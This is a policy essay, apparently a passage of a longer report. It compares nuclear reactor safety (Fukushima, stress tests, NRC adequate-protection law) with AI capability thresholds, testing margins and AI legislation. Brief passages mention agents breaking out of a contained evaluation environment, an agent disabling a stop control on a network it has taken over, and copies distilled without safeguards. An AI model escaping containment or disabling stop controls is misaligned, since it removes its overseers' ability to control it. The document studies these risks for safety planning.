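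People also usually have more time to respond to a reactor accident than to an AI failure. In most severe reactor accidents, a substantial period passes before core damage becomes unavoidable, so operators can diagnose the problem and restore equipment. Software agents can take many actions while a person reads the first alert. Later levels of protection that depend on human judgement are therefore less effective for AI than for reactors, unless the AI system stops automatically and waits.

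OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts that it will be hard to make the evidence for AI as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Measurements of how often layers of protection fail together may therefore not hold for the next model.

Level 5 has the weakest counterpart in AI. Plant owners and public authorities prepare and test emergency plans before a reactor starts, because they know where it stands and roughly how radioactive material would spread. Harm from an AI model could occur wherever its users or network connections reach. OpenAI investigates failed safeguards even when they cause no harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate, but the people affected may have no plan of their own. A company can at least shut down a model that it runs.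 If someone trains a copy on the model's answers, the copy can gain similar abilities without the safeguards, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns, and the original developer has no layer left to rely on.

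## Events beyond the design basis, from Fukushima to AI thresholds

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three of its six reactors melted. The plant had several layers of protection and backup power supplies for every reactor, but the tsunami was more than twice as high as the one its owner had prepared for, which made it a beyond-design-basis event. AI developers would face a similar situation if a model proved more dangerous than their thresholds and tests had allowed for.

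### The height of the wave

The plant's designers assumed that a tsunami would reach no more than 3.1 metres above sea level. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, they based this figure on the tsunami from the 1960 Chile earthquake, as measured at a port in the same prefecture. They had no records of tsunamis at the site itself, and treated this as support for the low figure.

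| Basis of the figure | Height |
|---|---|
| Original design, from the 1960 tsunami | 3.1 m |
| Seawalls | 5.5 m |
| Estimate by the plant's owner, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Trial calculation by the owner, 2007–2009 | About 15 m |
| Tsunami of March 11, 2011 | 14–15 m |

World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* gives a slightly different figure, 5.7 metres, for the wave height that regulations required the plant to withstand.

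The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), got the 15-metre result by assuming a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the Japan Trench, directly off the Fukushima coast. Its standard method relied on historical records and assumed that no earthquake there would produce a tsunami. TEPCO and the regulator decided the result needed more study, and TEPCO and other power companies asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the models. The review was unfinished when the tsunami came. TEPCO had raised the motors of some pumps after its 2009 estimate, but it took no interim measures against a 15-metre wave, and the regulator did not demand any.

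Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, although earthquakes of about that size had struck Chile and Alaska in the 1960s. Waiting for experts to agree was a defensible reason to put off an expensive seawall, but a weaker reason to put off cheap measures. If engineers had given the trial calculation only a 10 percent chance of being right, and it implied one such wave in 1,000 years, the yearly chance of a flood would have been 1 in 10,000, or about 0.4 percent over 40 years. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the accident at about $190 billion, so the expected loss over those 40 years would have been about $760 million, enough to pay for many watertight doors.

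### Thirteen generators and one flood

The earthquake shook the plant harder than its designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had caused notable damage to the safety equipment. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and when the plant lost outside power, the emergency diesel generators started as intended.

The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. The second arrived about ten minutes after that and flooded the site. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied cooling water to ten of the plant's 13 emergency generators. The other three were air-cooled and were not damaged, but the water submerged the basement electrical panels for two of them. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept running.

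The plant had both duplicate generators and generators of a different type, the usual defences against common-cause failure. Neither helped much, because water could reach the electrical panels of nearly all the generators. The flood also reached the batteries or their connections in three units, so operators there lost their instruments within about 15 minutes. Their blackout procedures were written on the assumption that the batteries would work.

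The fuel in Unit 1 was damaged four to five hours after the wave. Unit 3 still had battery power, and its core began to melt after about 43 hours. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran unattended for about 68 hours before it failed, and melting began at about 76 hours. Units 5 and 6 survived because their reactors had been shut down for some time and produced less heat, and because a cable TEPCO had installed years earlier let the working generator supply both.

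### Why the flood was a cliff edge

A cliff-edge effect is a sudden, large worsening caused by a small change in conditions. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. A 9-metre wave would have destroyed the pumps on the shore but left the electrical rooms dry. The actual wave was a few metres higher and flooded almost every power supply at once.

Japanese engineers had calculated the effects of earthquake shaking conservatively, which left a margin between the design figure and the point where equipment would break. They had no comparable margin against floods, which also cause more abrupt failures, because an electrical panel works normally until water reaches it and then stops.

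In a design-basis analysis, a 5.5-metre wall passes a check against a 5.5-metre wave, whether another metre of water would flood a car park or disable the reactors. Engineers can find a cliff edge only by calculating what happens in events beyond the design basis.

### What unit-by-unit studies missed

TEPCO's analysts began probabilistic studies of the plant in the early 1990s. They studied each reactor separately, as analysts elsewhere did at the time. They left out failures caused by flooding and long losses of power, and made optimistic assumptions about what operators could do.

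Hypothetical figures show how far wrong this can go. Suppose an analyst calculates that each of three reactors suffers core damage once in 100,000 years, and treats the three as independent. The chance that all three melt in the same year is then:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

If a wave high enough to flood the whole site comes once in 1,000 years, the true figure is about 10⁻³ per year, a trillion times higher.

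Adding the flood to each reactor's study would have corrected the frequency estimate, but the analysts would still have missed how the reactors affected one another. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged the power connection workers had just completed for that unit, and the debris and radiation slowed repairs. An explosion at Unit 3 disabled the line workers had prepared for venting Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 passed through shared ventilation into Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel, and blew up its building. TEPCO's severe-accident guidelines did not cover several reactors failing together.

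In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it got into the room that housed the reactor's emergency power system. An analyst could have learned from this smaller accident that the generators and panels were vulnerable to water from any source, without needing to predict a tsunami.

### Raising the hazard until something fails

European governments responded within weeks by asking for "stress tests" of their nuclear plants. Seventeen countries took part, including Switzerland and Ukraine. Plant owners did the calculations, national regulators reviewed them, and teams from other countries checked the regulators' reports.

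For earthquakes and floods, engineers started at the design basis and estimated how much more severe the event could become before the fuel was damaged. They also assumed, regardless of likelihood, that the plant lost its outside power supply, then its emergency generators, then any further backup, and worked out how many hours remained at each step. At every stage they looked for cliff edges and for changes that would move them further away.

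This is a deterministic method without an acceptance criterion. It produces a margin, such as metres of water or hours without power, whereas a design-basis analysis produces a pass or fail. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that operators at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or their source of cooling water. It estimated that improvements across the European Union would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion.

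A weakness of the exercise was that nobody had set how much margin was enough. The Commission found no technical reason to close any plant, and each country decided which improvements to require. A draft IAEA guide has since made the idea routine. It uses "beyond design basis external event" for a hazard set above the design level to measure the margin and reveal cliff edges.

### Portable pumps for an unknown accident

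American regulators focused on equipment. In 2012 the NRC ordered plant owners to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. It made the requirement permanent in 2019 as section 50.155 of its regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*.

Owners must be able to keep the cores and the used fuel cool and protect the containment buildings, whatever caused the loss. In the industry's scheme, operators first rely on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can deliver more equipment within 24 hours.

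Because the equipment is not tied to a particular accident, it can help in one that nobody listed, which is its main advantage over a longer list of accidents. But workers can use it only if they have time, clear roads and pipes to connect it to.

Commissioners also disagreed about how well to protect the equipment. NRC staff had proposed requiring it to survive the higher flood and earthquake levels that owners had calculated since Fukushima. A three-to-two majority removed that requirement, preferring to address higher hazards plant by plant. The final rule requires reasonable protection only against hazards as severe as those in the plant's design basis. The objection is that a flood above the design basis, which is what the pumps are for, could also disable the pumps. An owner can meet the rule by storing them on low ground that stays dry in the original flood estimate.

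### Design extension conditions

The IAEA's international standard *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1, Rev. 1, 2016) has engineers design for some severe accidents, which it calls "design extension conditions". They choose accidents that are worse than the design-basis ones or involve additional failures, and add practicable equipment to prevent them or limit the damage.

The standard divides these events into accidents in which the fuel stays largely intact and accidents in which the core melts. *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (Luis Hernandez, 2024), a set of training slides on the standard, lists examples of the milder kind, including a station blackout, a failure to shut down the chain reaction, and a pipe break combined with the loss of one emergency cooling system. Some of these examples come from engineering judgement and others from probabilistic studies. For core melts, the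 containment has to withstand the accident while equipment cools the molten fuel.

The rules are looser than those for the design basis.

| | Design-basis accidents | Design extension conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Conservative | Realistic calculation allowed |
| Single-failure criterion | Applies | Does not apply |
| Required outcome | Little or no radiological effect outside the site | Protective measures limited in area and time are enough |
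| Equipment | Safety systems | Separate features, as independent of the safety systems as practicable |

The looser rules for events beyond the design basis are a compromise. If engineers had to apply every design-basis rule to a core melt, the cost might discourage them from considering one at all. The looser rules require them to plan for it, but with less certainty that the plan will work.

The idea predates the 2016 edition, which made it stricter in light of Fukushima. Designers must leave enough margin to avoid cliff edges. For equipment that forms the last defence against a large release, they must also leave margin for natural hazards more severe than those in the design basis. Hernandez illustrates this with an 18-metre embankment against tsunamis at the Hamaoka plant in Japan. Plants must have connections for portable equipment, and each reactor on a site needs its own safety systems.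 The IAEA revised its general standard on safety assessment at the same time. According to IAEA (2025) training material, assessors must now also consider sites with several facilities and the resources those facilities share.

Extending the design to cover more accidents still leaves some uncovered, because an accident can always be worse than the worst one on the list. The standard therefore says that accidents leading to large or early releases must be "practically eliminated", meaning physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Engineers can sometimes show from physics that an accident is impossible, but showing that one is extremely unlikely depends on a probability estimate, which has the same weaknesses as any other. Participants at a 2013 IAEA conference concluded that engineers still needed guidance on practical elimination and on how to treat very unlikely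 events with very large consequences.

### Where AI has cliff edges

An AI model's usefulness for a long task can rise abruptly when someone gives it better tools. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes the whole task in about 4 percent of attempts:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Someone then adds software that detects a failed step and lets the model try it once more. If the second try is independent of the first, each step now succeeds 99 percent of the time:

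0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The success rate has gone from 4 percent to 74 percent without any change to the model. The gain would usually be smaller with real tools, because they miss some errors and a model often repeats its own mistakes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, while the underlying skill improves smoothly. The example above fits their argument, because success at each step rises only from 90 to 99 percent. But an attacker needs the whole task to work, so the harm follows the steep curve of success on the whole task. Their finding is most useful to testers, who can measure success at single steps to anticipate the steep rise, much as plant operators could measure how far the water is below the electrical panels as well as whether the panels still work.

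Releasing a model's weights creates a different kind of cliff edge. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, restrict who uses it or add a filter when someone discovers a dangerous use. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things. If a better set of tools appears a year later, it will work with every copy. Theft of the weights has the same effect, though no one decided to take the risk.

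Thresholds create another cliff edge when developers treat danger just below the line as no danger. Protection then jumps at the threshold, though the danger may be rising steadily. Two models can be almost equally able to help a novice make a weapon, yet one gets full safeguards and the other gets none because it tested slightly below the line. Any rule with a fixed trigger for action creates some sharp change, but developers could add protection in stages, as European chemical-safety law does with its two quantity thresholds.

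Dangerous capabilities can also combine, as hazards did at Fukushima, where the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami destroyed the backup. A model that falls slightly short of the thresholds for both biology and autonomy might be more dangerous than one that clearly crosses either, if a user can combine the two abilities.

### How much margin between tests

A developer cannot test continuously, so a model that passes today may cross the threshold before the next test. How much margin this calls for depends on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every D months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

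2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of 4 months, the length of task that models can complete grows 1.7-fold in 3 months and 2.8-fold in 6.

Developers have used similar intervals. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after six months' worth of such improvements. Both companies also tied tests to increases in computing power.

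Several estimates support a doubling time of about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time in METR's data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives "roughly every four months". The three estimates are not independent, since much of this work starts from METR's measurements.

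METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 89 days from 2024, 131 days from 2023, and about 7 months from 2019. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Four months is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but a planner should also try the 89-day figure.

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The last column of the table gives the highest test result that would still leave six months before the model reached that limit.

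| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Highest acceptable result, tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 22 hours |

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, but the developer also needs time to build the safeguards. If the developer tests every 3 months and needs 2 months to prepare, the margin has to cover 5 months of growth, a factor of 2.4, so the developer would have to act at 17 hours. If the test might also understate the true length by half, the developer would have to act at about 8 hours.

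Measurement error can be far larger than that. METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ about 24-fold, which equals about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. For the strongest models, the uncertainty in a single test is therefore a bigger problem than the interval between tests. METR also distrusts its tasks beyond 16 hours, so a limit of 40 hours would be far outside the range it trusts, though a trigger at 8 would be within it.

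The smooth curve is also a simplification, because ability jumps when a developer releases a new model instead of growing steadily within one. Testing every new model before use would catch much of that growth, but the margin would still have to cover models that staff use while training continues and improvements that outsiders make after release. Developers cannot recall downloadable weights after a later test, so the margin for those models has to last as long as anyone uses the copies. If ability doubles every four months, even one year would need an eightfold margin. Growth from tools alone is probably slower, because much of the measured growth comes from new models.

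### Nuclear remedies applied to AI

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds with enough margin to allow for uncertainty both in estimating the risk and in reducing it. Their paper followed a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

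The second uncertainty is easy to overlook. If a developer believes that its filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests but they stop only 95 percent, five times as many get through as it expects. A threshold based on the 99 percent figure would then be too high, even if the tests of the model's ability were perfect.

Raman and colleagues also want developers to test how capabilities interact and how models interact with one another, which would help with models that fall just below several thresholds. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin. But Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range of plausible values and no clear threshold, so setting the size of the margin will partly require judgement.

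A fairly direct counterpart to the European stress test would be to give a model more attempts, then better tools, then further training on the dangerous task, and report the point at which its success rate starts to climb steeply. OpenAI did part of this when it trained its gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the weights. It is hard to know how far to go, though. Engineers can raise the assumed flood level metre by metre until the plant fails, but effort has no natural scale, and testers cannot include a tool that nobody has built yet.

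To plan for design extension conditions, a developer would assume that a main safeguard has already failed and prepare for the consequences. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was beyond the evaluation's design basis because the evaluation's safety depended on the agents staying inside their contained environment. Developers could also assume that their weights have been stolen, or that a model they judged to be below a threshold has turned out to be above it. As in a reactor, the extra measures would have to be independent of the safeguards assumed to have failed.

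The closest AI equivalent to portable pumps is a way to stop a model whatever has gone wrong, such as OpenAI's central control over its research models. The American dispute about where to store the pumps applies here too, because if the stop control runs on the same network as the model, an agent that has taken over the network might disable it.

Developers also run many copies of a model at once, and the copies share every flaw. Testing one agent at a time therefore resembles TEPCO's separate studies of each reactor. A combined test would have to show what many copies do when they can communicate and whether staff can handle simultaneous alerts from all of them.

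OpenAI did better than TEPCO in one respect. It paused some of its work on Astra before it had a firm answer, while TEPCO left its 15-metre estimate with reviewers and changed nothing. Pausing was fairly easy for OpenAI because the model was still on its own computers.

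## "Adequate protection" and "reasonable assurance" in nuclear and AI law

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause work on Astra and when the model was safe enough to release. The owner of an American reactor needs a licence from the NRC, which may issue one only if it has reasonable assurance that the plant will give the public adequate protection. Adequate protection is the level of safety the law requires, and reasonable assurance is how confident the regulator must be that a plant reaches it. Some frontier AI bills have used similar wording, but the laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

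### The Atomic Energy Act and the Fermi reactor

Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the regulator to ensure that the use of nuclear material will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define the phrase. The NRC treats "no undue risk" as equivalent, and "reasonable assurance" comes from its regulations. White cites an NRC memo explaining that the standard does not mean eliminating all risk.

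The Supreme Court considered the standard in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In 1956 the AEC had let a group of companies start building the Enrico Fermi reactor, a fast breeder, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. Engineers had little experience with fast breeders, and the AEC's expert committee had advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure this one could run safely at that site. Trade unions sued, arguing that the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction began.

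The Court ruled for the AEC by seven votes to two. To permit construction, the AEC needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general kind could operate at the site without undue risk. It could leave the definite finding on safety until the companies applied to operate the plant. The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a licence once the companies had spent millions of dollars. The Court answered that the companies were building at their own risk and might lose all the money they spent.

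The reactor got its operating licence. In October 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident shows that a regulator can have reasonable assurance and still miss a way for the plant to fail, but it does not show that the Court misread the law.

### A floor that cost cannot lower

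As engineers find ways to make reactors safer, the regulator has to decide when to make the owners of existing plants install them. The NRC calls such changes backfits. Under a 1970 rule, it could order a backfit that gave substantial additional protection required for public safety. The Kemeny commission on Three Mile Island found that the rule had not forced the NRC to review older plants systematically. An NRC task force later complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have made plants less safe.

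In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased protection and the benefit justified the cost. The rule exempted changes needed to prevent undue risk, but the NRC said in its explanation of the rule that the exemption did not cover new interpretations of undue risk. The agency could therefore consider cost when deciding how much safety the law required.

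The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when ordering backfits. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway in *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The court read the Act as setting up two tiers of protection. The NRC must determine what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, regardless of cost. It may also require more, and for these extra measures it may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it likes. The judges conceded that "adequate" implies some discretion, but found support for their reading in the Act's history and in the Fermi decision.

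A made-up example shows how much depends on the tier. Suppose a new valve would halve the chance of a disaster at a plant from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 200,000, and the plant has 20 years left to run. If the disaster would cost $190 billion, about as much as Fukushima, the valve is worth:

(1/100,000 − 1/200,000) × 20 × $190 billion = $19 million

At $30 million, the valve fails the cost test, so the NRC cannot order it as an extra measure. But if the NRC decides that adequate protection requires the valve, the owner has to install it even at $300 million.

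The example also shows why the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the 1985 rule encouraged too much reliance on PRA. If the true chance of disaster is twice the calculated one, the valve is worth $38 million and passes the cost-benefit test. Decisions about safety improvements beyond adequate protection can therefore depend on a probability that analysts may have badly wrong. The NRC can act to ensure adequate protection without calculating such a probability.

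The NRC used both tiers after Fukushima. In 2012 it required plants to have portable pumps and generators, which it considered necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost. In 2015 the commissioners decided against requiring some older plants to fit filters that would trap radioactive material when operators vented the containment. The filters would have gone beyond adequate protection, and staff had calculated that they would reduce the risk to the public too little to justify requiring them.

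### Why the standard has no number

The two tiers work only if someone can tell where adequate protection ends. In its 1988 rule, the NRC promised not to consider cost in defining, redefining or enforcing adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the rule also needed "objective criteria" to separate necessary measures from extra ones. Without them, the group argued, NRC officials who thought a change too expensive could declare that a plant already had adequate protection and then reject the change on cost. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), but left the group free to challenge how the NRC applied it.

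The NRC uses engineering judgement to decide case by case what protection is adequate, and presumes that a plant which complies with its regulations meets that standard. In practice, the rules therefore set the minimum standard, including the 2,200 °F limit on cladding temperature and the single-failure criterion. The presumption can be overridden. In 2012, the NRC concluded from the Fukushima accident that plants which met every rule needed more equipment.

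The agency has also refused to put a number on reasonable assurance. In 2009 opponents of a licence renewal for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey wanted its owner to show with 95 percent confidence that a corroded steel shell around the reactor was thick enough. The commissioners held that reasonable assurance rests on sound technical judgement and compliance with the rules, and does not correspond to 95 percent or any other percentage. NRC staff accept 95 percent in calculations of a pipe break, but only as one piece of evidence for the overall finding.

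In 2023, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft of Part 53, the new licensing route, that would have required applicants to meet the numerical safety goals of 1986, which until then had only informed decisions. The commissioners rejected this requirement. One of them, David Wright, proposed letting each applicant choose and justify its own measure of risk. White argues that the staff's version would in effect have forced every applicant to do a detailed PRA and ruled out other ways of showing that a plant was safe.

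A legal limit on total risk would also make a plant's right to operate depend on the latest estimate. If the limit for core damage were 1 in 10,000 a year, a plant with a calculated risk of 0.9 in 10,000 would be lawful. If analysts then revised a pump's failure rate and the total rose to 1.1 in 10,000, the plant would be breaking the law, though nothing in it had changed. Conversely, an estimate that missed an accident sequence could let a dangerous plant pass. Without a number, however, people living near a plant cannot find out how safe "adequate" is, or check whether the NRC has quietly lowered the standard.

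### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, came closest to bringing the nuclear wording into AI law. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million, and aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. In the early drafts, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. A later draft added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

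AI companies objected, and in August 2024 legislators replaced the phrase with a duty to take "reasonable care". They also dropped a proposed state office for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The amended bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings.

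The change of wording looks small, but reasonable care is the ordinary test of negligence in American law, and judges applying it do weigh cost. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them at the time, yet the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it would have saved. Judge Learned Hand, who decided that case, later put the test as a formula. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L:

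B < P × L

A negligence test that weighs a safeguard's cost against the expected harm it prevents is a probabilistic standard. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster by 90%. If the chance without it is 1 in 100, the safeguard prevents $45 million in expected harm a year, and leaving it out is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents only $4.5 million, and the developer may lawfully omit it. Nobody currently knows which probability is closer to the truth for a frontier model.

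Under the nuclear standard, the NRC need not weigh cost against safety benefit for a measure that adequate protection requires. The early drafts of SB 1047 only partly followed that standard, since deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" can also involve cost and no state agency would have licensed models. But they put more weight on what the developer could show in advance than a reasonable care standard does, which focuses more on the developer's conduct.

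Kierans and colleagues see an advantage in the negligence test, because a company cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that its competitors are equally careless. They argue that voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may therefore already carry legal weight. If OpenAI used the exception in its own framework to lower its safeguards because of a competitor, a court might still ask whether that was reasonable.

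### Laws that hold developers to their own promises

California took a different approach in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. A developer that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which can fine it up to $1 million for a violation.

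The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which dangers a company's framework must address, but it does not set a level of safety that a model has to meet. A company that set its thresholds very high and followed them could comply with the law and still release a dangerous model.

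New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

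| Law or bill | What it demands | Does it set a level of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Adequate protection, whatever the cost | Yes, as judged by the NRC |
| SB 1047, early drafts | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Yes, but undefined |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Yes, but cost counts |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No |
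| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes, but undefined |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | No |

Even the duty to follow a framework may bind a company less than it appears. The AI commentator thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. With separate documents, a company can promise the state less than it promises the public. There is also a legitimate reason to separate them, since a company that could be fined for every departure from an ambitious policy would have a reason to make the policy less ambitious.

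These laws are still useful to a future regulator. The NRC presumes that a compliant plant is adequately protected, and that presumption depends on decades of written rules. Published frameworks and incident reports would give an AI regulator a basis for writing its own rules.

### Proposals to let the government block a model

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law since June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding rules. Quartz (2026) reports that the company proposed fines based on a developer's worldwide revenue that would increase with repeated violations.

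In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce, whom the developer could pay, would report such a danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend the model.

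A limit on what a model "could" cause resembles a deterministic limit because it leaves out likelihood. But read literally, it might cover almost any capable model, since many things could contribute to $1 billion in damage. A judge would probably ask how likely the harm was, and the government would have to provide the kind of estimate that AI risk modellers still find very difficult to make.

Amodei asked for broader powers on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the general pace of development. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or organisations they license would test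 the models. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

The proposal on pace would use capability thresholds. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the government should block models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary of the plan, a qualified agency would set both the thresholds and the safety requirements. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, for this role. The agency could act even if a model posed no imminent danger.

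Amodei's proposal is closer to reactor licensing than anything in state law, because a public body would decide what counts as safe enough. He writes that risks can be made "very small" but never zero, which is roughly what the NRC means by adequate protection. However, he does not define unacceptable risk or bar the agency from considering cost. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but objects that Amodei has not explained who would decide whether one was good enough, and suspects that a determined company could manipulate the assessments.

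The law would apply to both Amodei's company, Anthropic, and its competitors. Anthropic has at least accepted some of the burden itself. It delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and says it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

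Other lawmakers want a ban instead of a safety standard. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, and Casar renewed the call for a ban in response to Amodei's essay (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A regulator enforcing a ban would need to decide whether a system was superintelligent, but not how much protection would make it acceptable.

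### Whether the nuclear standard would work for AI

The best reason to apply the adequate-protection standard to AI is that it separates the decision about how much safety is required from the decision about how much more to provide. AI companies now make both together, and an executive judging whether a safeguard is good enough knows what another month of delay would cost and what competitors are doing. Under an adequate-protection rule, the regulator would set the minimum on safety grounds alone, and commercial pressure could affect only safeguards beyond it. OpenAI could not lower its safeguards below the minimum because a rival had done so.

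Cost would still affect the decision. The NRC lets a plant owner choose the cheapest of several ways to reach adequate protection, and an AI regulator could likewise let a developer choose between, for example, stronger filters and a smaller group of customers. An official who knows that a requirement would bankrupt a company may also be slower to call it necessary. The law can forbid officials to cite cost as a reason, but if the standard has no criteria, a court will find it hard to tell whether cost influenced them.

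Critics can also object that a rule against weighing cost makes less sense for AI than for reactors. If the NRC refuses a licence, electricity can come from other sources, but delaying an AI model might keep researchers from finding a medicine or a hospital from repairing its software before an attack. Those losses would be to safety as well as money. A regulator could count the safety losses, but not the developer's lost revenue, when deciding what best protects the public. This would make the calculation much harder, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

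The burden of proof may matter more than the wording. A reactor cannot operate until its owner satisfies the NRC, while under Anthropic's draft bill a developer could release a model unless the government satisfied a judge. Suppose tests suggest that a model might be able to help a novice make a weapon, but the evidence is inconclusive. Under a licensing system the model would have to wait, while under the draft bill the developer could release it. Anthropic's own precaution with Claude Opus 4 was closer to the licensing approach.

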